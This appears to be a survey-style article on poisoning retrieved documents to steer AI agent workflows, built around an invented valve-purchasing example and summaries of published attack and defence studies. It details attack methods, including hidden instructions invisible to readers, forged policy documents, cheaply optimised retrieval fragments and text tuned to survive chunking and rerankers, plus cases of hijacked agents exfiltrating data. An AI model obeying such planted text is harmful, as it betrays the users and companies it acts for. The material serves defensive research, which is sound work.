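# Poisoning Retrieved Documents to Steer AI Workflows, and Defences Based on Source Provenance and Trust

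## How documents reach an AI workflow and shape what it does

Workflow steering is an attack on AI systems that search a collection of documents before they decide or act. The attacker plants a document in the collection, or alters one already there, so that the system finds it and changes its aim, plan, criteria or actions.

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. Its own knowledge stops at its training, so developers add a search component and have the model answer from the documents it finds. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The collection of documents is the corpus, and the component that ranks them against a query is the retriever. Many products now also run a workflow, a chain of model steps that plans, searches, decides and acts. The central problem, according to *A Survey of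 Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is that an attacker who can write to the corpus doesn't need to touch the model or the user's request.

### An invented example: buying valves

In this invented example, a manufacturer needs 5,000 valves and has offers from three suppliers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The purchasing manager asks an AI workflow to choose one under the company's rules and prepare the payment. The workflow searches the company's files and the web, and retrieves five documents.

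| Document | Where the workflow finds it | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing policy | Company files | Staff with editing rights |
| Alder's delivery record | Company files | Warehouse staff |
| Birch's quotation | Company files, where a clerk saved it from an email | Anyone who can email the purchasing desk |
| Cedar's product page | The web | Cedar, or whoever controls its site |
| Comparison of the three suppliers | The web | Anyone who can publish a page |

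Under the policy, the order goes to the cheapest supplier that has a valid safety certificate and can deliver within 30 days. Alder would win if the evidence were accurate, but an attacker who wants the order to go to Cedar wrote the comparison article.

A company's files commonly include documents written by outsiders, such as Birch's quotation. Customers also add text through reviews, support tickets and uploaded forms. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes a knowledge base that could hold pages from Wikipedia and Reddit alongside a hospital's patient records and staff notes. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can add only one item to the corpus, and describes this as practical wherever a corpus accepts text from unverified parties, as email systems and online sources do.

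### From a web page to the model's context

The comparison article must first get into a source that the workflow searches. For a company store, a person or a synchronisation program has to copy the file in. On the web, an attacker has to do little more than publish a page that a search engine picks up. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 works on RAG security. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe planting content at this stage, before any search takes place, but only 4 of the 56 that mainly present defences describe ones that work at this stage.

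Next the system splits the text into chunks, since a whole document is often too long to compare with a short query. In OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide for developers, the default chunk is 800 tokens long and shares 400 tokens with the next one. A paragraph from the middle of the article therefore lands in two chunks, which may not contain the title, author or date from the top of the page. OpenAI's search returns each result with the file it came from. Developers can also attach up to 16 attributes to a file, such as its date, and filter on them, but the filtering is reliable only if the values were entered correctly.

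An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system converts the query in the same way. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the query vector *q* and the chunk vector *d*:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

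The top line multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The bottom line divides by the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. For *q* = (3, 4) and *d* = (4, 3) the result is 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling *d* to (8, 6) leaves it unchanged. Scores range from −1 to 1. Real vectors have far more than two entries, but the arithmetic is the same. In OpenAI's worked example, a question about when people went to the moon scores 0.65 against a sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969, though they share no words. The same question scores 0.28 against a sentence about eating a moon cake.

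The retriever keeps the best few results, the top *k*. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the whole step compactly, with *E* for the embedding model and *D*₁ to *D*ₙ for the documents:

$$R(q,\mathcal{D})=\mathrm{Top}_k\left(\{\mathrm{sim}(E(q),E(D_i))\}_{i=1}^{N}\right)$$

OpenAI's service returns up to 10 results by default, or up to 50 if the developer asks for more. Chang and colleagues used *k* = 5 in their experiments. Some systems also use keyword matching or pass the candidates to a second ranking model. Either way, with *k* = 5, a planted chunk is retrieved if it scores above the fifth-best of the others, however large the corpus. The formula has no term for truth or authorship, so a forged test report and a genuine one about the same valves can score alike.

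Finally, the system assembles the model's context, which is the text available to the model when it produces its output. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, the manager's request and the retrieved chunks, one after the other, so the attacker's paragraph is now a few lines from the request.

### Evidence and instructions in one stream

Indirect prompt injection, named by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), exploits this arrangement. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model will read while doing a task for someone else. The paper lists web pages, social media posts, emails, code repositories and personal files as carriers, and reports that Bing's chat assistant could pick up instructions on a page that were invisible to the person viewing it. The attack is no longer confined to the laboratory. Chang and colleagues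 cite EchoLeak, in which a poisoned email extracted sensitive data without any action by the user.

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models. When a database receives commands and values through separate channels, it never treats a value as a command. A language model receives both through one channel and predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the application.

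The lack of separation between instructions and documents begins at the model's first layer. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that a conventional model represents a given token by the same vector whether it comes from an instruction or a document. The model has to infer the token's role from context, and it learns to do this only imperfectly.

Developers fence off retrieved text with markers and label each part of the context with a role, such as user or tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these practices as useful but not a hard security boundary. To see why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. When they then labelled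 an entire conversation as user text, style overrode the label. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with only 2%. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

Even if a workflow perfectly separated instructions from documents, it would still need to follow one of its five retrieved documents, the purchasing policy, whose two conditions should govern the choice. The model therefore can't disregard every rule it finds in a document, but if it accepts rules from any document, it can take its criteria from the comparison article. The article can also influence the choice without giving an instruction, by falsely reporting that Alder's certificate has lapsed. The model is supposed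 to use evidence from documents, and it can't detect that this claim is false from the sentence alone.

### The loop of plan, search and action

In plain RAG the system searches once and the model answers once. A workflow repeats the cycle, and the planner, the model step that divides the request into subtasks, chooses what comes next. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give a formal description. At step *t* the system has a working memory *M*ₜ, which starts with the user's request. The model picks an action *a*ₜ with a probability that depends on that memory:

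$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid M_t)$$

Here π is the model's policy, its way of choosing, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The action may be a search, a piece of reasoning, a tool call (a request to other software, such as an email program or a payment system) or a decision to stop. If it is a search, the system adds the result *o*ₜ to memory:

$$M_{t+1}=M_t\cup\{o_t\}$$

The cycle then repeats, so if the comparison article enters at the third step, every choice from the fourth step on depends on a memory that contains it. Some systems prune their memory as they go, which can remove the article's text but not the effects of decisions already made.

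Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a working system of this kind, built on an earlier generation of Claude models. A lead agent saves its research plan to memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, each with its own task and context, which search in parallel and return condensed findings. The lead agent reads these and either ends the research or revises its strategy and orders more searches. A final agent matches the claims in the finished report to sources. This check can show that a claim has a source, but it happens after the source has shaped the research.

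In the purchasing workflow, retrieved text can affect a later step at nearly every point:

| Step | What the workflow does | What retrieved text can change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Divides the job: find the rules, compare offers, check certificates, prepare payment | Nothing on a first run; on later runs, stored notes can colour the plan |
| Search | Looks up each supplier | The next queries, which reuse names and terms from the first results |
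| Read | Extracts prices, certificates and delivery times | The facts and criteria in the comparison |
| Revise the plan | Decides what still needs checking | Which subtasks the planner adds, drops or treats as finished |
| Call tools | Fetches bank details and drafts the payment | The choice of tool, the payee and the amount |
| Store notes | Records the choice and the reasons | Any later purchase that loads the note |
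| Hand over | Sends a summary to a payments agent | What the second agent takes as settled |

The hand-over needs particular care because it can hide where a claim came from. Another agent in the system may tell the payments agent in one line that Cedar won and that its certificate is in order, without citing the web page behind the claim. Stored notes carry the same risk, since a false note can outlast the session that produced it.

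Repeated searching also gives the attacker more chances, as Mishra and colleagues observe, because each search may return planted text. If one search has a 10% chance of returning the comparison article, the chance that ten independent searches return it at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Searches in a real workflow are related to one another, so the true figure could be well above or below this, but a low rate per search can still mean a high overall risk in a system that makes dozens of searches.

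A workflow can also rely on bad pages when no one is attacking it. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early versions of its agents consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in search engines, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts helped. An attacker can use the same methods as a content farm to pursue a more specific goal.

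### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker's intended result occurs. If the attacker wants the supplier Cedar to win the order, and it wins in 30 of 100 poisoned runs, the ASR is 30%. Knowing how often Cedar wins without the poison helps in interpreting this rate, because the attack has achieved little if Cedar already won 25 runs in 100.

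For attacks through retrieval the rate combines two events. The system has to retrieve the planted document, and the document then has to have its effect:

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{effect}\mid\text{retrieved})$$

If a workflow retrieves a malicious article in 20% of runs, and the article changes the decision in 70% of those, the attack succeeds in 14% of all runs. Chang and colleagues object that most earlier evaluations of indirect prompt injection skipped the retrieval step by assuming that the malicious text was already in the model's context. Under that assumption, the same article would have a 70% success rate.

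The choice of test matters just as much. Zverev and colleagues measured indirect injection against ordinary fine-tuned models, without their own defence, and counted an attack as successful when the output violated the original instruction as each test set defined it. The average success rate across the same models was 14.7% on one set of text tasks and 45.6% on another benchmark. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates compare unlike things, so they cannot show which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Their main examples are jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. The objection applies at least as strongly to workflows, where researchers may count a wrong sentence in a report as a success in one study and only a completed payment in another.

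## How steering a workflow differs from planting a false answer

In the first experiments in this line of research, the attacker had a narrower aim than deciding which supplier wins an order. The attacker chose a question and a wrong answer, then planted documents so that the system would give that answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) describe their attack in *PoisonedRAG* as the first to corrupt the knowledge of a RAG system. In one of their examples, the system names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI.

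### Two conditions for a false answer

A planted text must meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks in the top *k* for the chosen question, and the generation condition is that the model gives the chosen answer when it uses that text. These conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question ranks very high but offers no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts, one to match the question and one to support the false answer.

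They took 100 questions from each of three public test sets, with corpora of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and planted five texts per question. In the main version of the attack, the attacker couldn't read the corpus or query the retriever or the model. With Google's PaLM 2 answering from the top five results, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of questions in the three sets. Without an attack, it answered 70%, 80% and 83% correctly. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the output. Checking by hand gave similar figures, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4 on the first set.

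They also ran simpler attacks on the same questions, again with five planted texts each. The table gives the attacker's share of the five retrieved texts, followed by the attack success rate, for two of the test sets.

| What the attacker planted | Natural Questions: share, success | HotpotQA: share, success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% |
| The false statement alone | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% |
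| An instruction to give the false answer | 73%, 62% | 99%, 93% |
| Both parts (PoisonedRAG) | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% |

Repeating the question filled every place but almost never changed the answer, so retrieval alone isn't enough. The table also shows that in the full attack on Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved texts came from the attacker, so the model rarely had to weigh a planted text against a true one. The results for the false statement alone give a rough idea of what happens when there is more competition. It took an average of about half the places and still succeeded 69% of the time, although that average may combine questions where all five texts were planted with others where none were.

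PaLM 2 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current models. But later work has relaxed the conditions of the original experiment. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one text per question and reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) also drops the assumption that the attacker knows the question. It reviews 12 earlier attack variants and finds that each needed some privilege, such as access to the retriever, a way to tamper with the user's query, or advance knowledge of the query or its topic. The attacker in *MIRAGE* plants a single document, written to suit questions that different kinds of reader might ask. In tests with long documents from fields such as biomedicine and finance, this attack outperformed the earlier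 ones on real questions that had not been used to construct it.

### The formal definition, and what it leaves out

Arzanipour and colleagues define RAG poisoning formally. The attacker adds a set of poisoned documents to the original corpus $\mathcal{D}$, which produces a larger corpus:

$$\mathcal{D}'=\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}}$$

For a trigger query *q\**, the attack succeeds if the retriever *R* returns at least one of the poisoned documents:

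$$R(q^*;\mathcal{D}')\cap\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{poi}}\neq\emptyset$$

They also define a version in which common words tied to a topic act as triggers. An attacker interested in valve purchases might choose "valve", so that any query containing the word activates the attack. Arzanipour and colleagues describe two objectives: making the system produce harmful or false output, and forcing particular content, such as a brand name, into its responses.

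The test for success covers only retrieval, so it measures neither objective. By this test, repeating the question in Zou and colleagues' experiment would count as a complete success, though it changed only 3% of the answers. Chen and colleagues also require the final answer to express the attacker's claim. That test suits a system that searches once and answers once, but a workflow can repeat a false claim in its notes, find a correction two searches later and still order from the right supplier.

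Steering a workflow therefore requires a further condition. The planted text's influence must survive later searches, comparison with other evidence and any change of plan, and it must alter a decision or an action. If *A\** is the set of final decisions or actions that the attacker wants, one way to measure the effect is to run the same request on the clean and poisoned corpora and take the difference:

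$$\Delta=P(a\in A^*\mid\mathcal{D}')-P(a\in A^*\mid\mathcal{D})$$

If Cedar wins 25% of clean runs and 60% of poisoned ones, Δ is 35 percentage points. A false sentence in the workflow's notes changes this figure only if it affects who gets the order.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides an agent's work into eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation of the result, and reflection on the agent's own output. Planted text enters during retrieval, and the system has a chance to notice a contradiction at several later stages. For example, if a false claim shapes the reasoning in 70% of runs and a later check corrects half of those, 35% of runs remain affected.

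Workflows aren't necessarily safer than systems that answer once, because the planner chooses which checks to run. A planted text that leads the planner to treat the check as unnecessary brings the figure back up to 70%. A workflow also turns errors into further actions. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that a combination of actions can harm an agent's user even when each action is authorised. Chu adds that a document found in a routine search can corrupt an agent's memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later.

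### What the attacker may want to change

An attacker who wants to influence the valve purchase has at least five possible aims, and each leaves different traces for the purchasing manager to find.

| Aim | Effect on the purchase | What the manager could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the goal | The workflow tries to get Cedar the order, whatever the policy requires | Reasons that don't fit the policy |
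| Add a subgoal | It chooses correctly, but also emails the rivals' quotations to an outsider | Nothing in the recommendation; an extra email in the log |
| Change a decision criterion | It picks the fastest supplier instead of the cheapest | Sound reasoning from an unfamiliar rule |
| Redirect searches | It looks for complaints about Alder and never looks for any about Cedar | Accurate citations, with a gap in what the workflow looked up |
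| Change the choice of tool | It takes bank details from a web page instead of the company's supplier register | The right supplier with the wrong account number |

*OWASP ASI01*, written by Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey for the AI monitoring company Galileo, gives invented examples of two of these aims. In one, a damage report sent to an insurer gives its claims agent the extra task of collecting a month of other customers' claims and emailing a summary to the attacker. The agent uses its ordinary database and email permissions throughout. In the other, text in a contract leads a law firm's intake agent to classify a clause as standard. A second agent then skips its detailed review, and a third lowers the risk score. The false classification changes which checks take place, so later agents lose the chance to correct it.

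The aims can also overlap. A new criterion usually changes the searches, because a workflow looking for the fastest supplier will check delivery times before prices. Replacing the goal gives the attacker the most control but may be the easiest change to spot, because the result has to look reasonable to a manager who remembers the original request. Changing one criterion leaves the request intact and lets the workflow do the rest of its job properly.

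### Three ways to give Cedar the order

In the purchasing example, suppose that the true facts are these:

| Supplier | Price per valve | Safety certificate | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $40 | Valid | 24 days |
| Birch | $42 | Valid | 28 days |
| Cedar | $46 | Valid | 12 days |

The purchasing policy selects the cheapest supplier that meets its two conditions. With *p(s)* for a supplier's price, *c(s)* = 1 for a valid certificate, *d(s)* for delivery time and *L* for the limit in days, the choice is:

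$$s^*=\arg\min_{s:\;c(s)=1,\;d(s)\le L}\;p(s)$$

All three suppliers qualify under the policy's limit of *L* = 30, and Alder has the lowest price. Giving the order to Cedar would cost the company an extra $6 per valve, or $30,000 for 5,000 valves.

**A false price.** The attacker's comparison article gives Cedar's price as $38. This changes one input, *p*(Cedar), and the rule then selects Cedar. But Cedar's own product page gives $46, and so will its invoice. If the workflow drafts a payment of $190,000 and Cedar bills $230,000, even a simple accounting check will stop the payment.

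The article contains an instruction, invisible to a human reader, telling the workflow to recommend Cedar. The attacker doesn't need to change any of the formula's inputs, because the aim is to make the workflow ignore the formula. The weakness of this approach is that a manager who asks for the reasons behind the recommendation will find either that Alder was cheaper or that the workflow has made something up.

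The attacker invents a policy by emailing the purchasing desk a document that looks like an amendment to the company's rules. A clerk saves it in the company files, as happened with Birch's quotation. The amendment requires valves for pressurised equipment to come from a supplier that can deliver within 14 days, which changes *L* from 30 to 14. All nine facts in the table remain true, but Alder and Birch no longer qualify, so the workflow correctly selects the only supplier left.

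Fact-checking works best on the false price because someone other than the attacker has published the true one. A checker can extract the claim, find Cedar's page and compare the two prices. Other false claims are harder to test. To refute a report that Alder's certificate has lapsed, the checker needs access to the issuer's records and must give those records more weight than an article.

The invented policy would pass the same kind of check. A program that verified every price, certificate and delivery time in the final recommendation would find no errors. If it also looked for a source for the 14-day limit, it would find the forged amendment in the company's own files. The amendment doesn't plainly contradict the original policy either, since companies often set stricter rules for special equipment. The only false claim is that the company issued it, and research into valves or suppliers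 wouldn't expose that. The program would have to check who wrote the document and whether that person had the authority to change purchasing rules. The workflow could settle the matter quickly by consulting an up-to-date register of approved policies.

### Steering by instruction and steering by evidence

The hidden instruction works if the model treats text in a document as a command from the user or developer. With the false price, the model does its normal job but starts from a false premise. Separating commands from data would therefore stop only the hidden instruction.

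Zou and colleagues compared planted instructions with PoisonedRAG, which plants false facts. On Natural Questions, the instructions succeeded 62% of the time and PoisonedRAG 97%. Most of this gap may come from retrieval rather than from models being more easily misled by false facts, since the instructions made up 73% of the retrieved texts, against 96% for PoisonedRAG. On HotpotQA, where both kinds of text made up nearly all of the retrieved texts, the success rates were 93% and 99%. Both methods worked well on these older models once the text reached them.

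The two attacks differ more in how a defender can detect them. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught prompt injections with few false alarms, and they consider false knowledge stealthier. They also tested defences that don't depend on spotting a command. One rewords the user's question before the search, and another measures a text's perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts its wording. Neither was sufficient against PoisonedRAG. False text can have ordinary wording, so perplexity is at best indirect evidence of an attack.

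According to Bhavsar and colleagues, the hardest instructions to detect use the normal language of the business, like the line about a standard clause in the contract example. They estimate that most guardrails catch only one or two of seven attack types, but they give no test results for this, and Galileo sells a competing product. Still, such instructions are hard to detect because genuine contracts and policies contain the same kind of language.

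| Attack | What is false | Checking facts about suppliers | Scanning for planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False price | Cedar's price | Likely to catch it | Nothing to find |
| Hidden instruction | Possibly nothing | Nothing to check | May catch it, especially if the wording is unusual |
| Invented policy | The company's authorship | Finds every fact correct | Finds a normal-looking business rule |

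The invented policy combines the two methods. It controls what the workflow does, as an instruction would, but it enters as evidence of what the company requires. It doesn't need to address the model or mention Cedar. A filter that removed every rule would catch it, but would also remove the real policy.

### How OWASP divides the risks

OWASP, an open community known for its lists of common software security risks, publishes separate top-ten lists for language-model applications and for agents. *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* came out in December 2025 (OWASP, 2025), and the new language-model list followed in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026).

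Workflow steering falls mainly under two entries in OWASP's agent list. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first, Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01), as malicious content altering an agent's objectives or decision path. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft's assistant, as an example. The second, Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06), involves poisoning document stores, memory or context to plant false knowledge, bias an agent's logic or trigger hidden behaviour, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

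ASI01 classifies an attack by its effect on the agent and ASI06 by the material it corrupts, so the same attack can belong to both. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), the co-lead for ASI06 treats persistence as the category's defining feature. By that standard, a web article that changes one purchase and leaves no trace in the system is only a goal hijack (ASI01). The forged policy is also context poisoning (ASI06), because it stays in the company's files and can affect the next order. Bhavsar and colleagues reach a similar view of a retail example, in which a supplier plants text in a product description to turn customers away from competitors. If the workflow then misuses its payment system, that part of the harm falls under Tool Misuse (ASI02).

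The language-model list is less specific about workflows. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, excessive agency third, data and model poisoning fifth, misinformation seventh, and vector and embedding weaknesses ninth. The hidden instruction clearly belongs under prompt injection, but document poisoning has no entry of its own. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI06*, which uses the 2025 edition, connects the agent list's poisoning entry to the language-model entries for prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and vector and embedding weaknesses.

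Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that OWASP supplemented its community vote for the 2026 ranking with a record of 7,714 real incidents. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Misinformation ranked far higher in that record than in the vote. None of the list's ten categories isolates workflow steering, so the record can't directly show how common it is. An analyst could reasonably file the forged valve policy under prompt injection because it sets a rule, or under data poisoning because it corrupts the company's files.

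## Getting a planted document retrieved

Planted text can serve the attacker's aims only if a search returns it. A sentence telling an AI system to recommend Cedar has little in common with a question about valve certificates, so a retriever will rank many genuine documents above it. Chang and colleagues measured how often such text is retrieved on its own, and how much it costs an attacker to make retrieval more likely.

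The researchers used 11 public test corpora, ranging from about 26,000 documents to 8.8 million, and 100 queries from each. For each query, they added one malicious text to the corpus and checked whether it reached the top five results. The text contained an instruction for the model to give a fixed answer, whatever the question. On its own, the text never reached the top five in any corpus.

This result applies to off-topic text. In a separate test with an older embedding model, Chang and colleagues planted one false statement about the subject of each question and added nothing to improve its ranking. The false statement reached the top five for 56% of questions on Natural Questions, 46% on MS MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. The false price and the forged policy in the valve example have the same advantage, because both are about buying valves.

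### One part to rank, another to act

To get any text retrieved, Chang and colleagues divide it in two. A trigger fragment, *x*, makes the text match the query, and an attack fragment, *a*, carries whatever the attacker wants the model to read. In the main version of PoisonedRAG, the question itself served as the matching part, but here a program searches for something better. The planted text reaches the top *k* if:

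$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\Vert\,a)\big)>s_k(q)$$

The symbol ‖ joins the two fragments, *E* is the embedding model, and *s*ₖ(*q*) is the similarity between the query and the *k*-th best-matching legitimate document.

The attacker can't read the corpus, so they don't know how closely the competing documents match the query. In practice, they make the planted document match it as closely as possible. A program generates batches of short strings, attaches the attack fragment to each, and uses the embedding model to compute the vectors of the combined texts. It keeps the strings whose vectors are closest to the query's and generates more like them. This doesn't require access to the model's internals. The final string can look like a jumble of words loosely related to the question.

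A ten-token fragment put the planted text in the top five for 94% of queries on average. The rate was above 97% on eight of the 11 corpora, but lower on TREC-COVID (88%), ArguAna (78%) and MS MARCO (74%). The search cost $0.21 per query with embedding models from OpenAI and Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with Alibaba's, so an attacker could prepare for 100 queries for $21 to $76.

The attacker needs a good guess at which embedding model the target uses. On a corpus of financial questions, fragments made with one model in Alibaba's Qwen family worked 80% to 100% of the time on the others in that family. On OpenAI's model, fragments made with any other model worked at most 30% of the time. Fragments made with OpenAI's model transferred better to other models, with an average success rate of 74% across all eight models tested, including OpenAI's own.

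### Competition from honest documents

A large corpus gave no protection in these tests. The attack almost always succeeded on FEVER, which has 5.4 million documents, but failed more than a fifth of the time on ArguAna, which has 87,000. Chang and colleagues found that the score of the fifth-best honest document (*s*₅(*q*) in the formula), which they call corpus competition, predicted the outcome better than corpus size. This score averaged about 0.64 on a medical corpus where the attack never failed. On MS MARCO, it was about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded.

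Five good documents on the right subject raise the fifth-best score, which stays the same however many documents on other subjects are added, even a million. One authoritative document therefore can't keep planted text out. In a search about delivery limits, the manufacturer's purchasing policy may rank first, but the next four documents in the company's files may be only loosely relevant, and the forged amendment has to beat only the last of them. Narrow, company-specific queries may therefore be easier targets than popular ones, though this extrapolates from public test sets.

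### What chunking does to planted text

The documents in those 11 corpora are short, averaging 46 to 232 words depending on the corpus, so a system would have little need to split them into chunks. A longer document can be split in the middle of the planted passage. The chunk that matches the query may then lack the false claim, while the chunk containing the claim ranks poorly.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) cut PoisonedRAG texts into chunks of 128 characters and found that the best chunk typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the query. That chunk size is extreme, at about 20 words. With OpenAI's default settings, any passage of up to 400 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk, though the surrounding text can still lower that chunk's similarity to the query.

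*Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to survive this processing. The attacker knows the question but can't access the target system, even to send it queries. The attacker trains a small language model to write planted passages, and scores its attempts with stand-in retrievers and a stand-in answering model. The training covers passages cut at random points and questions in different wordings. The finished passages average about 31 words, and the attacker hides one in an otherwise harmless document.

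The target system split text into chunks of 128 tokens and gave its model the top three chunks. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer 88% of the time with Meta's Llama 3, compared with 54% for the best of four earlier attacks. Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success by 7%, compared with 40–50% for the earlier attacks.

Hu and colleagues then removed the part of the training that prepares passages for the target's processing. The retrieval rate fell only from 100% to 91%, but the success rate with Llama 3 fell from 88% to 59%. Chunking can evidently spoil an attack even when the system still retrieves some piece of the planted text.

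Careless preprocessing can also add text hidden from human readers to the index. Hu and colleagues put their passages in the source code of a fictitious academic's home page and styled them so that browsers wouldn't display them. They present this as a way for site owners to deter scraping. A RAG system had answered 40 questions correctly from the original page, but it could answer only 2 of them from the altered one. Indexing only the text that a browser displays would block this particular method.

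### How far a reranker helps

Many systems pass the retriever's candidates to a reranker, a second model that processes the query together with each candidate and keeps the best few. Reranking is slower than comparing vectors, but it can assess whether a passage answers the question.

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a reranker on ordinary questions and passages, with no examples of attacks. They appended the user's question to every candidate passage, so a planted text gained nothing by repeating the question. They planted five texts for each of 500 questions, and the reranker chose five passages from the retriever's top 100. The table gives attack success rates on Natural Questions with Llama 3.

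| Planted text | No reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| Claim that the true answer is out of date | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| False statement alone | 37.0% | 27.6% |
| Text adapted to rerankers in general | 91.8% | 63.0% |
| Text adapted to this reranker | 82.2% | 72.2% |

The reranker stopped nearly all the successful attacks that used the planted instruction, but only about a quarter of those that used the plain false statement. The adapted texts read like direct, confident answers to the question, which developers want a reranker to rank highly. In the last row, the attacker also has a copy of the reranker and uses its scores to choose small spelling changes to about 1% of the text. With one planted document instead of five, this version still succeeded 59% of the time.

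The generally adapted text did worse against more competition here too, with its success rate falling from 76% to 63% when the reranker considered 100 candidates instead of 40. The reranker also raised clean accuracy from 33.4% to 37.4%, which gives developers a reason to use one even if they aren't concerned about attacks.

In other studies, the benefit of reranking depended on the attack and the reranker. Hu and colleagues added an off-the-shelf reranker to their target, and their attack's success rate fell only from 88% to 78%. When Nie and colleagues combined chunking with a reranker, PoisonedRAG's success rate with GPT-4o fell from 88% to 13%. They then designed an attack to account for both steps, which succeeded 92% of the time.

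A reranker can even help the attacker. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing attacks on Amazon product search, where a seller edits one product's listing to get it recommended. Cedar similarly controls its own product page. The reranker was Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model that planted text can also influence. With the retrieved candidates held fixed, adding this reranker raised the attacks' success by 16.5 percentage points on average. Passing on only its top five candidates, instead of all ten, lowered their success by 4.6 points.

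Yin and colleagues then ran the full search, and about a fifth of the edited listings that had ranked tenth dropped out of the top ten. The success rate fell most for a stock instruction to override the model's task, from about 44% when they assumed that the system would retrieve the listing to 15% in the full search. For one attack that worked the shopper's query into its text, the rate rose slightly, from 50% to 54%.

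The five studies give their attackers different advantages, so their success rates don't form a single ranking.

| Study | What the attacker can write | What the attacker knows or can use |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | One new item per query | The query, and vectors from the embedding model |
| Hu and colleagues | One passage per question, in a document that the system will index | The question, and stand-in models |
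| Yang and colleagues | Five documents per question, or one in a further test | The question and, in one version, the reranker |
| Nie and colleagues | A limited number of new or altered documents | The question, and either similar models or the reranker's scores |
| Yin and colleagues | One existing product listing | Depends on the attack: from no access at all to full access to the model |

### Queries that the workflow writes itself

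Nearly all of these attacks start from a query that the attacker knows or can guess. In a workflow, the user's request doesn't reliably predict the searches that follow, because the planner writes its own queries. When Chang and colleagues asked an email agent how many deal discrepancies occurred each day and of what types, it searched for "deal discrepancies". In one of their email tasks, planted text that copied the user's question reached the top five results only 56% of the time, while text with an optimised fragment always did.

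An attacker can prepare for some variation in how a query is worded. On most of the 11 test corpora, rewording the query lowered the retrieval rate of Chang and colleagues' attack by less than 10%, and optimising for several wordings at once recovered the loss. A planner's queries may also be easier to guess than a person's if they consist mostly of names and standard terms, such as a supplier's name followed by "safety certificate". The evidence is limited, since the email tests used only ten questions and Yin and colleagues did not test query rewriting.

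The risk that builds up over repeated searches also depends on how much the searches differ. If search *i* returns the planted text with probability *p*ᵢ, the earlier calculation for independent searches becomes:

$$P=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

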